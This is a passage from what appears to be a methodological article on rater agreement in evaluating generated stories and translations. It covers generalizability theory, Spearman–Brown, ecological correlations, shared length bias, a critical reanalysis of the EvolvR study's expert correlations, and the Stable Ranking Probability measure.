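Authors also apply the labels to other coefficients. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a collection of annotated videos, reports AC1 values from 0.78 to 0.95 and, citing Landis and Koch, describes them as substantial to near-perfect. For its surgery videos, AC1 was 0.782 and raw agreement 83%. Because the decision had two outcomes, those figures imply a Fleiss-type kappa of roughly 0.2, at the border of "slight" and "fair". AC1 may be the better coefficient for such data, but Landis and Koch meant their labels for kappa. The ICC has its own conventions. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement measures in language research, notes that ICC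 values above 0.75 often count as strong. Koo and Li, whose guideline it cites, class anything under 0.50 as poor, which would include the 0.49 that Park and colleagues call moderate.

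## Why averaging over many texts raises agreement

The two invented raters from the first table correlate at 0.94 on the three models' averages but at 0.125 on stories that share a prompt. Averaging accounts for much of this gap. A rater who is too generous to one of model A's stories will be too harsh on another, and these errors mostly cancel over many stories. Other disagreements disappear entirely, and one kind does not shrink however many stories the raters read.

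Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational testing, is a way to tell them apart. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, introduces it with a writing exam. People write essays on several prompts, several raters mark every essay, and each mark is a sum of separate effects. A study of generated stories has the same layout, with language models in place of the examinees.

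### The parts of a score

On one criterion, the score that rater $k$ gives to model $m$'s story for prompt $p$ is

$$x_{mpk} = \mu + s_m + i_p + r_k + (si)_{mp} + (sr)_{mk} + (ir)_{pk} + e_{mpk}$$

The overall average is $\mu$. The letters $s$, $i$ and $r$ stand for system (the model), item (the prompt) and rater. Severity, which was $s_k$ in the ICC formula, is $r_k$ here.

- $s_m$: how good model $m$'s stories are overall
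- $i_p$: how much higher or lower stories on prompt $p$ score, whichever model wrote them
- $r_k$: how lenient or severe rater $k$ is
- $(si)_{mp}$: how well model $m$ does on prompt $p$ in particular (a dull writer may have one good ghost story)
- $(sr)_{mk}$: rater $k$'s steady liking for model $m$, perhaps for its plain style
- $(ir)_{pk}$: rater $k$'s taste in prompts, such as impatience with dragons
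- $e_{mpk}$: everything else

The last term covers a reader's slips and moods, but also their sincere and lasting reaction to one story. A single round of scoring can't separate the two, so *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), a study of language models used as judges, collected every score three times.

From here on, letters without an index stand for variances. $s$ is how much the models differ in overall quality, and $sr$ is how much raters differ in how they like particular models.

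### Two formulas

Suppose two raters score the same texts and a researcher pools all the scores into one correlation. The covariance in Pearson's $r$ comes only from effects that both raters' scores contain, which are those of the model, the prompt and their pairing. Each rater's own variance also includes that rater's likings, tastes and leftover reactions. Severity adds the same amount to every score a rater gives, so it adds no variance. The correlation is therefore about

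$$r_{\text{text}} \approx \frac{s + i + si}{s + i + si + sr + ir + e}$$

For the model-level figure, the researcher first averages each rater's scores for each model over $n$ prompts:

$$\bar{x}_{m\cdot k} = \mu + s_m + \bar{i} + r_k + \overline{(si)}_{m} + (sr)_{mk} + \overline{(ir)}_{k} + \bar{e}_{mk}$$

This correlation compares models, so anything that is the same for every model drops out. Severity drops out as before, and the prompts' average difficulty $\bar{i}$ drops out because all the models wrote on the same prompts. A rater's taste in prompts also drops out. For example, a rater who dislikes dragons marks down every model's dragon story, so that rater's averages for all the models fall by the same amount.

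Four terms remain. The effects $si$ and $e$ differ from story to story, so averaging over $n$ prompts divides their variances by $n$. The effects $s$ and $sr$ are the same in all of a model's stories, and averaging leaves them alone:

$$r_{\text{model}} \approx \frac{s + si/n}{s + si/n + sr + e/n}$$

Both formulas assume that the effects are independent and that both raters read every text. They also give the correlation expected with a large number of models. With only four or five models, the observed correlation can be far from that value.

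Here is how the terms behave, with invented but plausible variances for a five-point scale.

| Term | Variance | In the pooled text-level correlation | In the correlation of model averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s$, model | 0.10 | shared | shared |
| $i$, prompt | 0.10 | shared | drops out |
| $r$, severity | any | drops out | drops out |
| $si$, model on a prompt | 0.20 | shared | shared, divided by $n$ |
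| $sr$, liking for a model | 0.005 | private to a rater | private, full size |
| $ir$, taste in prompts | 0.05 | private | drops out |
| $e$, the rest | 0.345 | private | private, divided by $n$ |

At the text level, the shared variance is 0.40 out of 0.80, so $r$ is 0.50. The model-level correlation is 0.11/0.13225, or 0.83, with 20 prompts and 0.92 with 100. The raters are equally careful in all three cases. Averaging over 20 prompts reduces the leftover variance, the largest source of disagreement about single stories, from 0.345 to 0.017, and averaging over 100 reduces it to 0.003.

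The same variances also give the other text-level correlations. Setting $n$ to 1 in the second formula gives a correlation of 0.46 within a prompt. Within a model's stories, only $s$ and $sr$ drop out, and the correlation is 0.43.

If the effects are normally distributed and there are no ties, these numbers mean that two raters disagree about which of two stories on the same prompt is better roughly one time in three. When they compare two models by their averages over 100 prompts, they disagree about one time in eight.

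If a model happens to do well on the chosen prompts, both raters see those unusually good stories, and the $si/n$ in the numerator counts this luck as agreement. In Brennan's example, with three prompts and two raters, reliability is 0.88 if the prompts stay the same and 0.74 if the result must hold for other prompts. With the variances above, two raters who read stories from separate sets of 20 prompts would correlate at 0.76 instead of 0.83.

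### The disagreement that does not average out

As $n$ grows, the terms divided by $n$ vanish and the model-level correlation approaches

$$\frac{s}{s + sr} = \frac{0.10}{0.105} = 0.95$$

Adding prompts cannot raise agreement on model rankings past the limit set by raters' consistent preferences between models. If one rater likes model A's style, that preference affects their ratings of all of A's stories, so averaging over a thousand more stories does not remove it.

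A ceiling of 0.95 is harmless, but it follows from a very small $sr$. Anand estimated the ceiling from 350,000 scores that language models gave to the answers of 42 systems. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the ceiling was 0.60 for nine judges, including a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, and 0.80 for the six current judges alone. On AlpacaEval 2, another question set, one judge from the full pool would need 153 questions to match two judges with 30.

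These judges are programs, and human raters may have stronger or weaker preferences among models. A ceiling of 0.60 corresponds to an $sr$ two-thirds as large as $s$. Using that value in the worked example lowers the text-level correlation only from 0.50 to 0.46, but lowers the model-level correlation with 100 prompts from 0.92 to 0.59.

Averaging can even reduce agreement. From the second formula, adding prompts raises the correlation only if

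$$\frac{s}{sr} > \frac{si}{e}$$

The left side of the inequality is the ratio of what raters share to what they don't share in their views of the models overall, and the right side is the same ratio for what is specific to one story. In the worked example the ratios are 20 and 0.58, so averaging raises agreement greatly. If raters respond to single stories in similar ways but have settled and conflicting preferences among the models, the inequality reverses and averaging lowers agreement.

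Something close to this happened in *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026). Eight language models summarized Bangla sentences in one to five emojis, and three fluent speakers rated all eight summaries of each of 290 sentences. Each pair of raters correlated weakly on single summaries, at 0.17 or 0.18. The rank correlations between the raters' average scores for the eight models were −0.36, 0.07 and 0.00. Claude-3-Haiku came first when the researchers left out one rater and last when they left out another.

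The reason is a large $sr$. Raters disagreed about the systems by more than the systems' averages differed, and rating more sentences would not fix that. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that a reliability of 0.8 would take 27 raters, but even that may be too few. The averages varied less than expected from the raters' conflicting preferences alone, so the standard estimate of $s$ is zero. If the systems don't differ, no number of raters can rank them reliably.

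### Averaging over raters

A study can also average over people. If several raters score each text, their mean is steadier than any one rater's score, and this helps at both levels. Suppose a share $R_1$ of the variance in one rater's scores is shared with other raters and the remaining $1 - R_1$ is private. Averaging $K$ raters leaves the shared part alone and divides the private part by $K$. The reliability of the average is then

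$$R_K = \frac{R_1}{R_1 + (1-R_1)/K} = \frac{K R_1}{1 + (K-1)R_1}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. It converted the five students' single-rater ICC of 0.49 to 0.83. In the worked example, one rater's text-level reliability of 0.50 becomes 0.80 for the average of four raters. That average would correlate at 0.80 with the average of four other raters on the same texts.

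Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, checked the formula on WordSim-353, in which 13 people rated how similar 353 pairs of words are. The ICC was 0.59 for one rater, and the formula predicts 0.95 for the average of 13. They then collected the ratings twice more from online workers, with 13 ratings per pair each time. Agreement between the two new collections was 0.57 for single ratings and 0.94 for averages. They recommend publishing the reliability of both single ratings and averages, since the first describes the rating process and the second describes the data that people use.

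The formula also runs backwards. For HANNA, Chhun and colleagues report ICCs for the average of three workers, from 0.28 for surprise to 0.56 for complexity. For a single worker, these correspond to

$$R_1 = \frac{R_K}{K - (K-1)R_K}$$

or 0.11 for surprise and 0.30 for complexity. Reaching 0.8 would take about 31 workers per story for surprise and 10 for complexity.

Averaging over $K$ raters divides every private term by $K$, including a rater's liking for particular models, which adding prompts doesn't reduce. The table applies this to the worked example, with four raters as in the EvolvR panel.

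| Prompts | Correlation between two single raters' model averages | Correlation between two four-rater panels' model averages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| no limit | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Four-rater panels reach 0.95 with only 20 prompts, which is as high as single raters could ever get.

Spearman–Brown overstates the gain from adding prompts because the formula shrinks all the private variance, while extra prompts shrink only part of it. In Brennan's exam, it predicts that doubling the prompts from three to six would raise reliability from 0.74 to 0.85. The actual figure is 0.82, because adding prompts doesn't reduce the variance from raters' preferences for particular examinees. The error is more obvious in the worked example, where Spearman–Brown predicts that going from 20 prompts to 100 would give a reliability of 0.96,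 which is above the ceiling.

Noise in human scores also limits how well an automatic metric can appear to perform. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, point out that a metric could return every system's true quality and still correlate below 1 with human averages, because those averages come from a limited number of judgements. If a metric captured exactly what the raters' scores have in common, its correlation with one rater would be the square root of the correlation between two raters. In the worked example, that is 0.91 for model averages over 20 prompts and 0.71 for single texts. A metric that correlates at 0.7 with one person's scores for single stories may therefore have almost no room to improve that correlation.

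### Group averages and individual cases

Social scientists found the same gap in census data. Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, examined the relation between being Black and being illiterate in the United States in 1930. The correlation was 0.203 across individuals. It was 0.773 across states, using the percentage of each state's population in each category, and 0.946 across the Census Bureau's nine large regions.

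Grouping can also reverse the direction of a correlation. Immigrants were more often illiterate than people born in the country, and the correlation across individuals was 0.118. Across the nine regions it was −0.619, because regions with more immigrants had lower illiteracy overall. Robinson concluded that researchers can't substitute correlations between groups for correlations between individuals, although many well-known studies of crime, voting and birth rates had done so.

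Robinson's formula connecting the levels carries over to raters. Let the groups be models, let the individuals be texts, and let the two variables be two raters' scores. If a share $b$ of each rater's variance lies between models, then

$$r_{\text{text}} = b\, r_{\text{between}} + (1-b)\, r_{\text{within}}$$

where $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation of the models' averages and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation among stories by the same model. In the worked example with many prompts, $b$ is only 0.13. The formula gives 0.13 × 0.95 + 0.87 × 0.43, which is 0.50 again. The nearly perfect agreement about models contributes only a quarter of that total, because models account for so little of the variation in scores.

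A high $r_{\text{between}}$ therefore puts almost no constraint on $r_{\text{text}}$. Suppose $s$ and $si$ are both 0.05, $e$ is 0.90 and the other variances are zero. Two raters then correlate at 0.10 on single texts, but their averages over 100 prompts correlate at 0.85. A paper could truthfully report strong agreement on model rankings from scores that would be nearly useless for picking the better of two stories. Machine translation research shows the same gap in real ratings.

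Robinson's warning applies to criteria as well as raters. Chhun and colleagues found that rank correlations between their six criteria across stories ranged from 0.16, for relevance and surprise, to 0.62, for coherence and engagement. The correlations were higher across systems. A stronger system may well do better on every criterion, which makes the criteria look interchangeable in a table of model averages. But those averages don't imply that a story that follows its prompt closely is also likely to have a surprising ending.

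### A bias that every rater shares

If all the raters prefer longer stories, that preference adds to the numerators of both formulas, just as real quality does. Some models write longer stories than others, which adds to $s$, and each model's stories vary in length from prompt to prompt, which adds to $si$. If length is unrelated to how good the stories otherwise are, and the preference adds 0.05 to each term, the text-level correlation in the worked example rises from 0.50 to 0.56 and the model-level correlation with 20 prompts from 0.83 to 0.88.

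Raters' shared preference for length can also lower agreement if the longer stories are otherwise worse, because it then hides real differences in quality. But when length is unrelated to quality or increases with it, the shared preference always looks like reliability. Adding prompts and raters only makes the measurement of the biased ranking more precise.

Wei and Jia define a system's true quality as the average score it would receive from infinitely many human judgements. Human averages are then unbiased by definition, and any preference that all humans share counts as part of quality. This makes sense for a study that aims to predict human ratings. But if a study asks whether one model tells better stories, the definition rules out by assumption one of the main ways the ratings could mislead, which is that people may share a preference unrelated to how good a story is.

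Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated a case in which such a bias passes the usual checks. Three simulated language-model judges scored 120 short requests by learners of English, and Kishore made the judges, but not the simulated human raters, reward length. The judges' combined scores had a reliability of 0.93 and correlated at 0.88 with the human average. The bias had increased the variance that counts as signal.

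Kishore detected the judges' preference for longer texts by subtracting the human scores from the judges' scores and testing whether the difference grew with length. It grew by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length. Because the data are artificial, they can't show how common such biases are. The test also works only because the human raters didn't share the preference. If they had shared it equally, the difference would have shown no trend.

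A bias that belongs to one rater, unlike a shared one, lowers agreement. In Sadab and Sakhawat's study, raters differed in how much they preferred longer output, even though the number of emojis explained 79% of the variance between systems' average ratings. One rater added 0.33 points per extra emoji, another added 0.09, and the third showed no clear preference. When ratings are averaged over many sentences, that difference becomes a disagreement about systems, so it adds to $sr$. If all three had added 0.33, they would have agreed much better about which systems were best, and the ranking would have followed length even more closely.

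Comparing outputs of equal length can expose both kinds of bias. Sadab and Sakhawat found 2,599 cases in which two systems had used the same number of emojis for the same sentence, and counted which system the raters preferred. In these cases, Gemini-2.0-Flash rose from sixth place to first. This method needs more care with stories, because a longer story may deserve its higher score for its character development, and matching on length would remove that advantage along with the bias.

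## The EvolvR study of four expert raters

In Wang and colleagues' story study, the four experts' scores correlate at 0.92 to 0.96 when averaged for each model. For single stories scored on one criterion at a time, each pair of experts has an average correlation of only 0.49 to 0.59. Averaging should produce a gap like this. Wang and colleagues also conclude that the experts strongly agree on how the models rank, and that they agree more on objective criteria than on subjective ones. The published figures only partly support each conclusion.

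### What the experts read

The stories came from four versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

- Base: the model as released
- Imitation: the model after fine-tuning on the HANNA stories rated above 3.5
- Pointwise: the model after reinforcement learning, with rewards from an evaluator that scores one story at a time
- EvolvR: the same, with rewards from an evaluator that reads two stories side by side

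The experts' average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, were as follows.

| Model | Relevance | Coherence | Empathy | Surprise | Engagement | Complexity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvolvR | 4.59 | 4.25 | 2.76 | 2.96 | 3.25 | 3.73 | 3.59 |
| Pointwise | 4.49 | 4.26 | 2.84 | 2.95 | 3.09 | 3.63 | 3.54 |
| Base | 4.40 | 4.34 | 2.64 | 2.74 | 3.10 | 3.58 | 3.46 |
| Imitation | 3.49 | 3.61 | 2.70 | 2.83 | 3.10 | 3.29 | 3.17 |

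The number of stories these averages cover is unclear. Wang and colleagues mention a human evaluation on "a sample of 500 stories", but the averages suggest a much smaller number. To four decimal places, all 24 are exact multiples of 1/80, and 80 whole-number scores with those averages could also produce the 24 published standard deviations. If 125 stories per model had each received four scores, the averages would be multiples of 1/500, and many are not.

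The 80 scores per model on each criterion probably come from four experts each rating the same 20 stories. The calculations below assume this where they need a number of stories. The 500 stories may belong to a separate comparison. Wang and colleagues also report how often each model's stories beat the base model's in head-to-head comparisons (64% for EvolvR, 56% for pointwise and 32% for imitation), but the exact percentages don't fit either 80 or 500 equally weighted judgements.

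The paper also describes the raters as four professional screenwriters in the main text, but as "professional annotators from our research team" in the ethics statement, which adds that they are trained in assessing creative writing and experienced in evaluating language models. These descriptions could both be true, but members of a research team may be more likely than outside screenwriters to share a view of what a good generated story looks like. That would raise their agreement without making their scores more valid.

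The four experts had two hours of training, with HANNA's human ratings as the benchmark, then scored 50 pilot stories and discussed their differences. The main evaluation began only once they had reached a Pearson's $r$ above 0.5 on the pilot. Wang and colleagues don't say whether every pair of experts had to pass that mark on every criterion. In the main evaluation, 16 of the 36 correlations are below 0.5.

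The list of criteria also changes. The results cover HANNA's six criteria, but the quoted rater instructions and the weights in the EvolvR model's reward have creativity in place of empathy. The description of the training session lists only five criteria, including "likability". These may be errors in the write-up, but they leave some doubt about which definitions the experts were given, especially for empathy.

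### The two sets of correlations

Wang and colleagues publish one table of correlations for the models' average scores and another for single stories. The table below combines them, with the experts labelled A to D. The last column was calculated for this report.

| | A, B | A, C | A, D | B, C | B, D | C, D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model averages | 0.949 | 0.933 | 0.916 | 0.952 | 0.961 | 0.958 | **0.945** |
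| Single stories, mean | 0.546 | 0.556 | 0.584 | 0.501 | 0.493 | 0.593 | **0.546** |
| Relevance | 0.718 | 0.880 | 0.815 | 0.747 | 0.664 | 0.861 | **0.781** |
| Coherence | 0.524 | 0.518 | 0.532 | 0.625 | 0.498 | 0.611 | **0.551** |
| Empathy | 0.611 | 0.619 | 0.658 | 0.417 | 0.488 | 0.579 | **0.562** |
| Surprise | 0.388 | 0.569 | 0.609 | 0.345 | 0.438 | 0.541 | **0.482** |
| Engagement | 0.440 | 0.380 | 0.490 | 0.362 | 0.398 | 0.477 | **0.425** |
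| Complexity | 0.595 | 0.369 | 0.397 | 0.509 | 0.472 | 0.491 | **0.472** |

The numbers are the same in the 2025 preprint and the version published in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. In the captions of the published version, the authors interpret the model averages as showing "a strong consensus on the overall model performance ranking". They describe agreement on single stories as moderate, and higher for objective criteria than for subjective ones.

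The model averages in the first row combine scores across all six criteria as well as across stories. If there were 20 stories per model, each expert's average for a model comes from 120 scores. The single-story correlations compare one score with one score, and the second row reports the average of six such correlations. Some of the gap between 0.945 and 0.546 therefore comes from averaging over criteria. A fairer comparison would correlate the model averages on each criterion separately, but Wang and colleagues don't report those correlations.

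In this study, the pairs of experts who agree more about single stories don't tend to agree more about the models. Experts B and D have the highest agreement on models, at 0.961, and the lowest on single stories, at 0.493. A and D have the lowest agreement on models but the second-highest on stories. With so few models, these differences could easily be due to chance.

### Is there a consensus on the ranking?

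Four models are too few for a correlation of 0.92 to be decisive. With so few points, $r$ has to exceed 0.950 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level, and three of the six pairs of experts, all involving expert A, fall short of that.

The threshold is so high because, with only four models, every value of $r$ from −1 to 1 is equally likely if two experts' averages are unrelated and normally distributed. The chance of a result at least as far from zero as the observed one is therefore $1 - r$. This chance is 0.084 for A and D and 0.039 for B and D.

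This objection is weaker for four experts than it would be for two. If all four experts' averages were unrelated, the chance that B, C and D would each correlate with A at 0.916 or more would be 0.042³, or about one in 13,500, so the experts clearly agree on something.

The experts may agree only that the imitation model is the worst. Its average rating is 3.17, while the other three models average between 3.46 and 3.59. It accounts for 69% of the variation among the four averages, and the ratings of two experts who both put it far below the rest will be highly correlated almost regardless of how they rate the others.

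To see how little the other three models matter, suppose one expert's averages are exactly the published ones. A second expert has the same four averages and also rates the imitation model lowest, but ranks the other three models in a different order.

| Second expert's order | Correlation with the first |
|---|---|
| EvolvR, pointwise, base (the same) | 1.00 |
| Pointwise, EvolvR, base | 0.98 |
| EvolvR, base, pointwise | 0.94 |
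| Pointwise, base, EvolvR | 0.89 |
| Base, EvolvR, pointwise | 0.89 |
| Base, pointwise, EvolvR | 0.85 |

The average of the six is 0.93, so two experts who ordered the top three models at random would typically correlate at about 0.93. The average in the study is 0.945.

The experts may still have agreed about the top three. One expert's averages probably vary more across models than the panel's, because averaging over the panel smooths out individual preferences. If the gaps among the top three were wider, a change in their order would lower the correlation more. But if both experts put the imitation model half a point below the average of the others, instead of 0.36 points as the panel did, they could rank the top three in opposite orders and still correlate at 0.92. The experts' separate averages would show whether they disagreed, but the paper gives only the panel's.

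Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found an extreme case of this outlier problem among the translation systems at a 2019 competition. Across 22 English-to-German systems, the automatic metric YiSi-2 correlated with human scores at 0.92. Without the two outlying systems, the correlation was −0.01, so the metric could be used to identify a very bad system but not to rank the other 20.

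Removing outliers doesn't always lower a correlation much. For English-to-Finnish translation, BLEU's correlation with human scores only fell from 0.97 to 0.94. The drop could be similarly small for the EvolvR panel, but nobody can tell from a correlation that includes the outlier.

Mathur and colleagues also propose a way to identify outliers without relying on the mean and standard deviation, which the outliers themselves distort. It measures each system's distance from the median human score and divides it by a scaled median of those distances:

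$$z = \frac{s - \text{median}(s)}{1.483 \times \text{median}(|s - \text{median}(s)|)}$$

Here $s$ is a system's human score, and they discard any system whose $z$ is beyond 2.5 in either direction. For the four story models, the median is 3.503 and the median distance from it is 0.0625. The imitation model's $z$ is −3.6, so the rule would remove it. (With four models, any such rule is rough.)

That would leave three models, too few for a useful correlation. Even four is a problem when the systems are close in quality. For German to English, Mathur and colleagues found that BLEU's correlation with human scores was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth, but −1 for those ranked first to fourth. When Gao and colleagues compared groupings, correlations of system averages were the worst at distinguishing between metrics and ranked them least stably, although the collections had between 5 and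 16 systems.

Wang and colleagues also trained a fifth variant, a second version of the EvolvR model. During its training, the evaluator compared each new story with a HANNA story instead of one by the base model. This version averaged 3.55, just above the pointwise model. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they included it in the correlations. It is missing from the detailed table of averages, which suggests that the correlations cover only four models but doesn't prove it.

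With five models, the 5% threshold for the correlation would fall to 0.878, and all six pairs of experts would pass. The imitation model would still have the most influence on the correlations. Using the published scores, two experts who put it last and ordered the other four at random would again correlate at 0.93 on average. Adding a model near the top makes it easier to show that a correlation differs from zero, but it doesn't show any more about the order at the top.

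### Where the imitation model falls behind

The imitation model's low average comes mostly from relevance and coherence, where it scores 0.91 and 0.73 points below the base model. It also scores 0.29 points lower on complexity, but the first two gaps make up 85% of the points it loses. The two models are level on engagement, and the imitation model is slightly ahead on empathy and surprise.

The paper prints one story from each model, all written for the same prompt about a character who gradually loses his compassion because of how society treats him. The imitation model's story begins with a man whose eyes have been torn out and who is thrown into a pit. He imagines catching a rabbit, then chatting in a pub, where a bartender talks about having to euthanize his daughter. At the end the man climbs out of the pit. The other three stories open with "In a bustling city" and follow an office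 worker who grows cold under the pressure of his job.

The researchers chose these single examples, but they fit the averages. A reader needs no expertise to see that the first story wanders and barely follows the prompt. Ranking the three office stories is much harder. In the base model's story, a kind colleague helps the worker recover his compassion, so the ending contradicts the prompt. In the EvolvR model's story, he loses his compassion and resolves to get it back. In the pointwise model's bleaker ending, he never recovers it. A reader could prefer any of the three.

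The top three models also have similar scores. Assuming 20 stories per model, the EvolvR model received 23 more points than the pointwise model across 480 scores each, an average of about six points per expert. An expert could erase a lead of that size by marking the EvolvR model one point lower on six of the 120 scores they gave it. The EvolvR model led the base model by 60 points, or an average of 15 per expert.

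The order also depends on the criterion. The EvolvR model leads on relevance, surprise, engagement and complexity, the base model on coherence, and the pointwise model on empathy. An expert who cared most about coherence would have some reason to prefer the base model, although the gap is under 0.1 points. The head-to-head results put the models in the same order as the averages, which gives the ranking some support, but Wang and colleagues don't report how far the experts agreed in those comparisons.

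### Do objective criteria get more agreement?

Relevance has the highest correlation for every pair of experts, averaging 0.78. No other criterion averages above 0.56. Relevance may be the most objective of the six criteria, since a reader can check a story against its prompt. If so, this result supports Wang and colleagues.

The other five criteria don't follow the pattern. The 2025 preprint used surprise as its example of a subjective criterion with low agreement, but engagement has a lower average correlation, 0.42 against 0.48. Surprise, engagement and complexity each have the lowest correlation for two pairs of raters. Empathy, which depends on how well a reader understood the characters' emotions, averages 0.56, about the same as coherence at 0.55.

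Much of the disagreement about surprise involves expert B. Agreement on surprise averages 0.39 for the three pairs with B and 0.57 for the three without B. Among A, C and D, agreement is slightly higher on surprise than on coherence (0.55). Choosing which expert to leave out after seeing the results can produce spurious patterns. Still, if leaving out one expert can move agreement on surprise from below coherence to above it, four experts are too few to show how much people in general agree about surprise.

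Part of relevance's lead may also come from the imitation model. The paper is unclear about whether Wang and colleagues pooled all the stories. If they did, differences between models count towards agreement on single stories, and those differences are much larger for relevance than for most other criteria. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, differences between models account for 23% of the variance in relevance scores, 13% for coherence, and only 1% for engagement.

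Robinson's formula makes it possible to estimate the size of this effect, with $b$ again the share of variance between models. If the experts agreed perfectly about the models on relevance, the correlation among stories by the same model would be

$$r_{\text{within}} = \frac{r_{\text{text}} - b}{1 - b} = \frac{0.78 - 0.23}{1 - 0.23} = 0.71$$

The table gives the same estimate for each criterion. These estimates assume that the researchers pooled the stories and that the experts agreed perfectly about the models. The second assumption makes the correction as large as it can reasonably be. The last column estimates the standard deviation of the difference between two experts' scores, a measure of how far apart they typically are.

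| Criterion | Mean $r$ | Variance between models | Estimated $r$ within models | Typical gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.78 | 23% | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Empathy | 0.56 | 1% | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Coherence | 0.55 | 13% | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Surprise | 0.48 | 1% | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Complexity | 0.47 | 4% | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Engagement | 0.42 | 1% | 0.42 | 0.73 |

Relevance keeps most of its lead, so differences between the pooled models can't explain all of it. Differences between prompts could also contribute, since some prompts are easier to follow than others, but it's impossible to tell how much from the published figures. Agreement on coherence drops to the level of surprise. The experts therefore agree well on relevance and moderately on the other five criteria, with about as much agreement on coherence as on the criteria that sound more subjective.

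Engagement has the lowest correlation of the six criteria, 0.42, but the second-smallest typical gap (last column). The experts gave most stories similar engagement scores, and when scores vary so little, even modest disagreements lower the correlation. The gaps are slight overestimates because the published standard deviations include differences in severity between experts, which the calculation can't remove. Even so, it would be wrong to conclude from the low correlation that the experts' engagement scores were the furthest apart.

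The order of the lower five criteria is uncertain. With 80 stories, a correlation of 0.48 between two experts has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.29 to 0.63, which includes the average for every criterion except relevance. Averaging over six pairs narrows the range somewhat, but less than six independent results would, because the pairs share experts and all read the same stories. A different set of stories could easily reverse the 0.06 difference between surprise and engagement.

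Including relevance also raises the overall agreement figures for single stories. The pairs of experts average between 0.49 and 0.59 with it and between 0.45 and 0.54 without it.

Other readers don't necessarily agree most about relevance. Wang and colleagues also calculated agreement among the online workers who rated HANNA's stories on the same six criteria. Agreement was highest on complexity, at 0.61. Relevance was second lowest, at 0.50, below surprise.

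Wang and colleagues say privacy rules protecting the annotators' identities prevent them from releasing the full ratings, so nobody outside the project can check these estimates against the experts' individual scores. They plan to publish the guidelines, the models' combined scores and detailed ratings for 500 pairs of stories. If those ratings keep each expert's scores separate and identify the model behind each story, other researchers could calculate the correlations within models directly and see how each expert ranked the top three models on that subset.

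## Whether a model ranking would survive a repeated study

The average scores that the four EvolvR experts gave each model correlate at 0.92 or higher, but one weak model could produce that correlation even if the experts didn't agree about the other three. Comparing more models doesn't always remove the problem. In data from a 2022 translation competition, the worst of 15 English-to-German systems accounts for 67% of the variation in the systems' average scores, while three others are within 0.02 points of each other. If two raters scored the worst system equally far below the rest and ordered the other 14 at random, their averages would still correlate at about 0.72.

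A correlation between raters also can't show whether the ranking depends on which texts were chosen, because both raters read the same ones. Someone choosing a model needs to know whether a new study with other raters and other texts would rank the models in the same order.

### Professional translators and 28 systems

The most direct test with professional raters used translations rather than stories. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, collected nearly 140,000 ratings of segments, usually single sentences. Professional translators marked each error as major or minor, and a formula converted the errors into a penalty score. The systems included one human translation for each language pair. The same three raters assessed every system's translation of a given source document.

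Riley and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that are in the same order in two rankings, minus the share that are in opposite orders. Without ties, a tau of 0.40 means that two raters agree on the order of 70% of the pairs.

| | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 15 | 13 |
| Documents | 181 | 181 |
| Segments | 1,315 | 2,037 |
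| Raters | 7 | 6 |
| Mean tau between raters, single documents | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Mean tau between raters, all shared documents | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The English–Chinese raters agreed less than the English–German raters about single documents but more about the overall ranking. Over all the documents they shared, two English–Chinese raters typically disagreed about the order of 6 of the 78 pairs of systems (8%), while two English–German raters disagreed about 16 of 105 (15%). A researcher who knew only the document-level figures would have put more trust in the English–German ranking, even though raters agreed on it less.

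Part of this reversal may come from how the researchers divided the work. Any two English–Chinese raters who shared documents shared 90 or 91 of them, while English–German raters shared only about 26 or 52. The English–German documents were also shorter, because they stopped after ten segments. The English–Chinese scores were therefore averaged over more text, which makes the averages steadier. Riley and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to the languages, because the systems, raters and document lengths also differed.

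### Stable Ranking Probability

Kendall's tau has the same weakness as Pearson's $r$. Many pairs of systems are so far apart that nearly every study ranks them correctly, and these easy pairs keep tau high and within a narrow range. Riley and colleagues proposed Stable Ranking Probability (SRP) as a measure that would respond to the close pairs. It is calculated from a set of studies that all follow the same design, as follows.

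1. In one study, test every pair of systems and list the significant differences.
2. In another study, look only at the order of the average scores.
3. Score 1 if every difference on the list has the same direction in the other study, and 0 if any is reversed.
4. Repeat for every ordered pair of studies, and average the results.

With $n$ studies, and $\text{SR}(e_1, e_2)$ for the 1 or 0 that results from checking study $e_1$ against study $e_2$,

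$$\text{SRP} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{e_1 \neq e_2} \text{SR}(e_1, e_2)$$

The significance test randomly swaps two systems' labels on some of the documents and recalculates the difference between their average scores. It does this 500 times. The real difference is significant if at most 5% of these repetitions produce a difference at least as large. The test swaps all the segments in a document together because they are not independent.

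Suppose three invented studies compare models A, B and C.

| Study | Order of averages | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A over C, B over C |
| 2 | B, A, C | A over C, B over C |
| 3 | A, B, C | A over B, A over C, B over C |

Studies 1 and 2 put A and B in opposite orders, but neither found a significant difference between them, so each study scores 1 against the other. Study 3 found that A was significantly better than B, but study 2 ranked B higher, so checking study 3 against study 2 gives 0. The reverse check gives 1 because both of study 2's significant findings hold in study 3. Five of the six checks succeed, so SRP is 0.83. The average Kendall's tau for the same studies is 0.56 because tau is lowered by every reversal of A and B, even when neither study found a significant difference between them.

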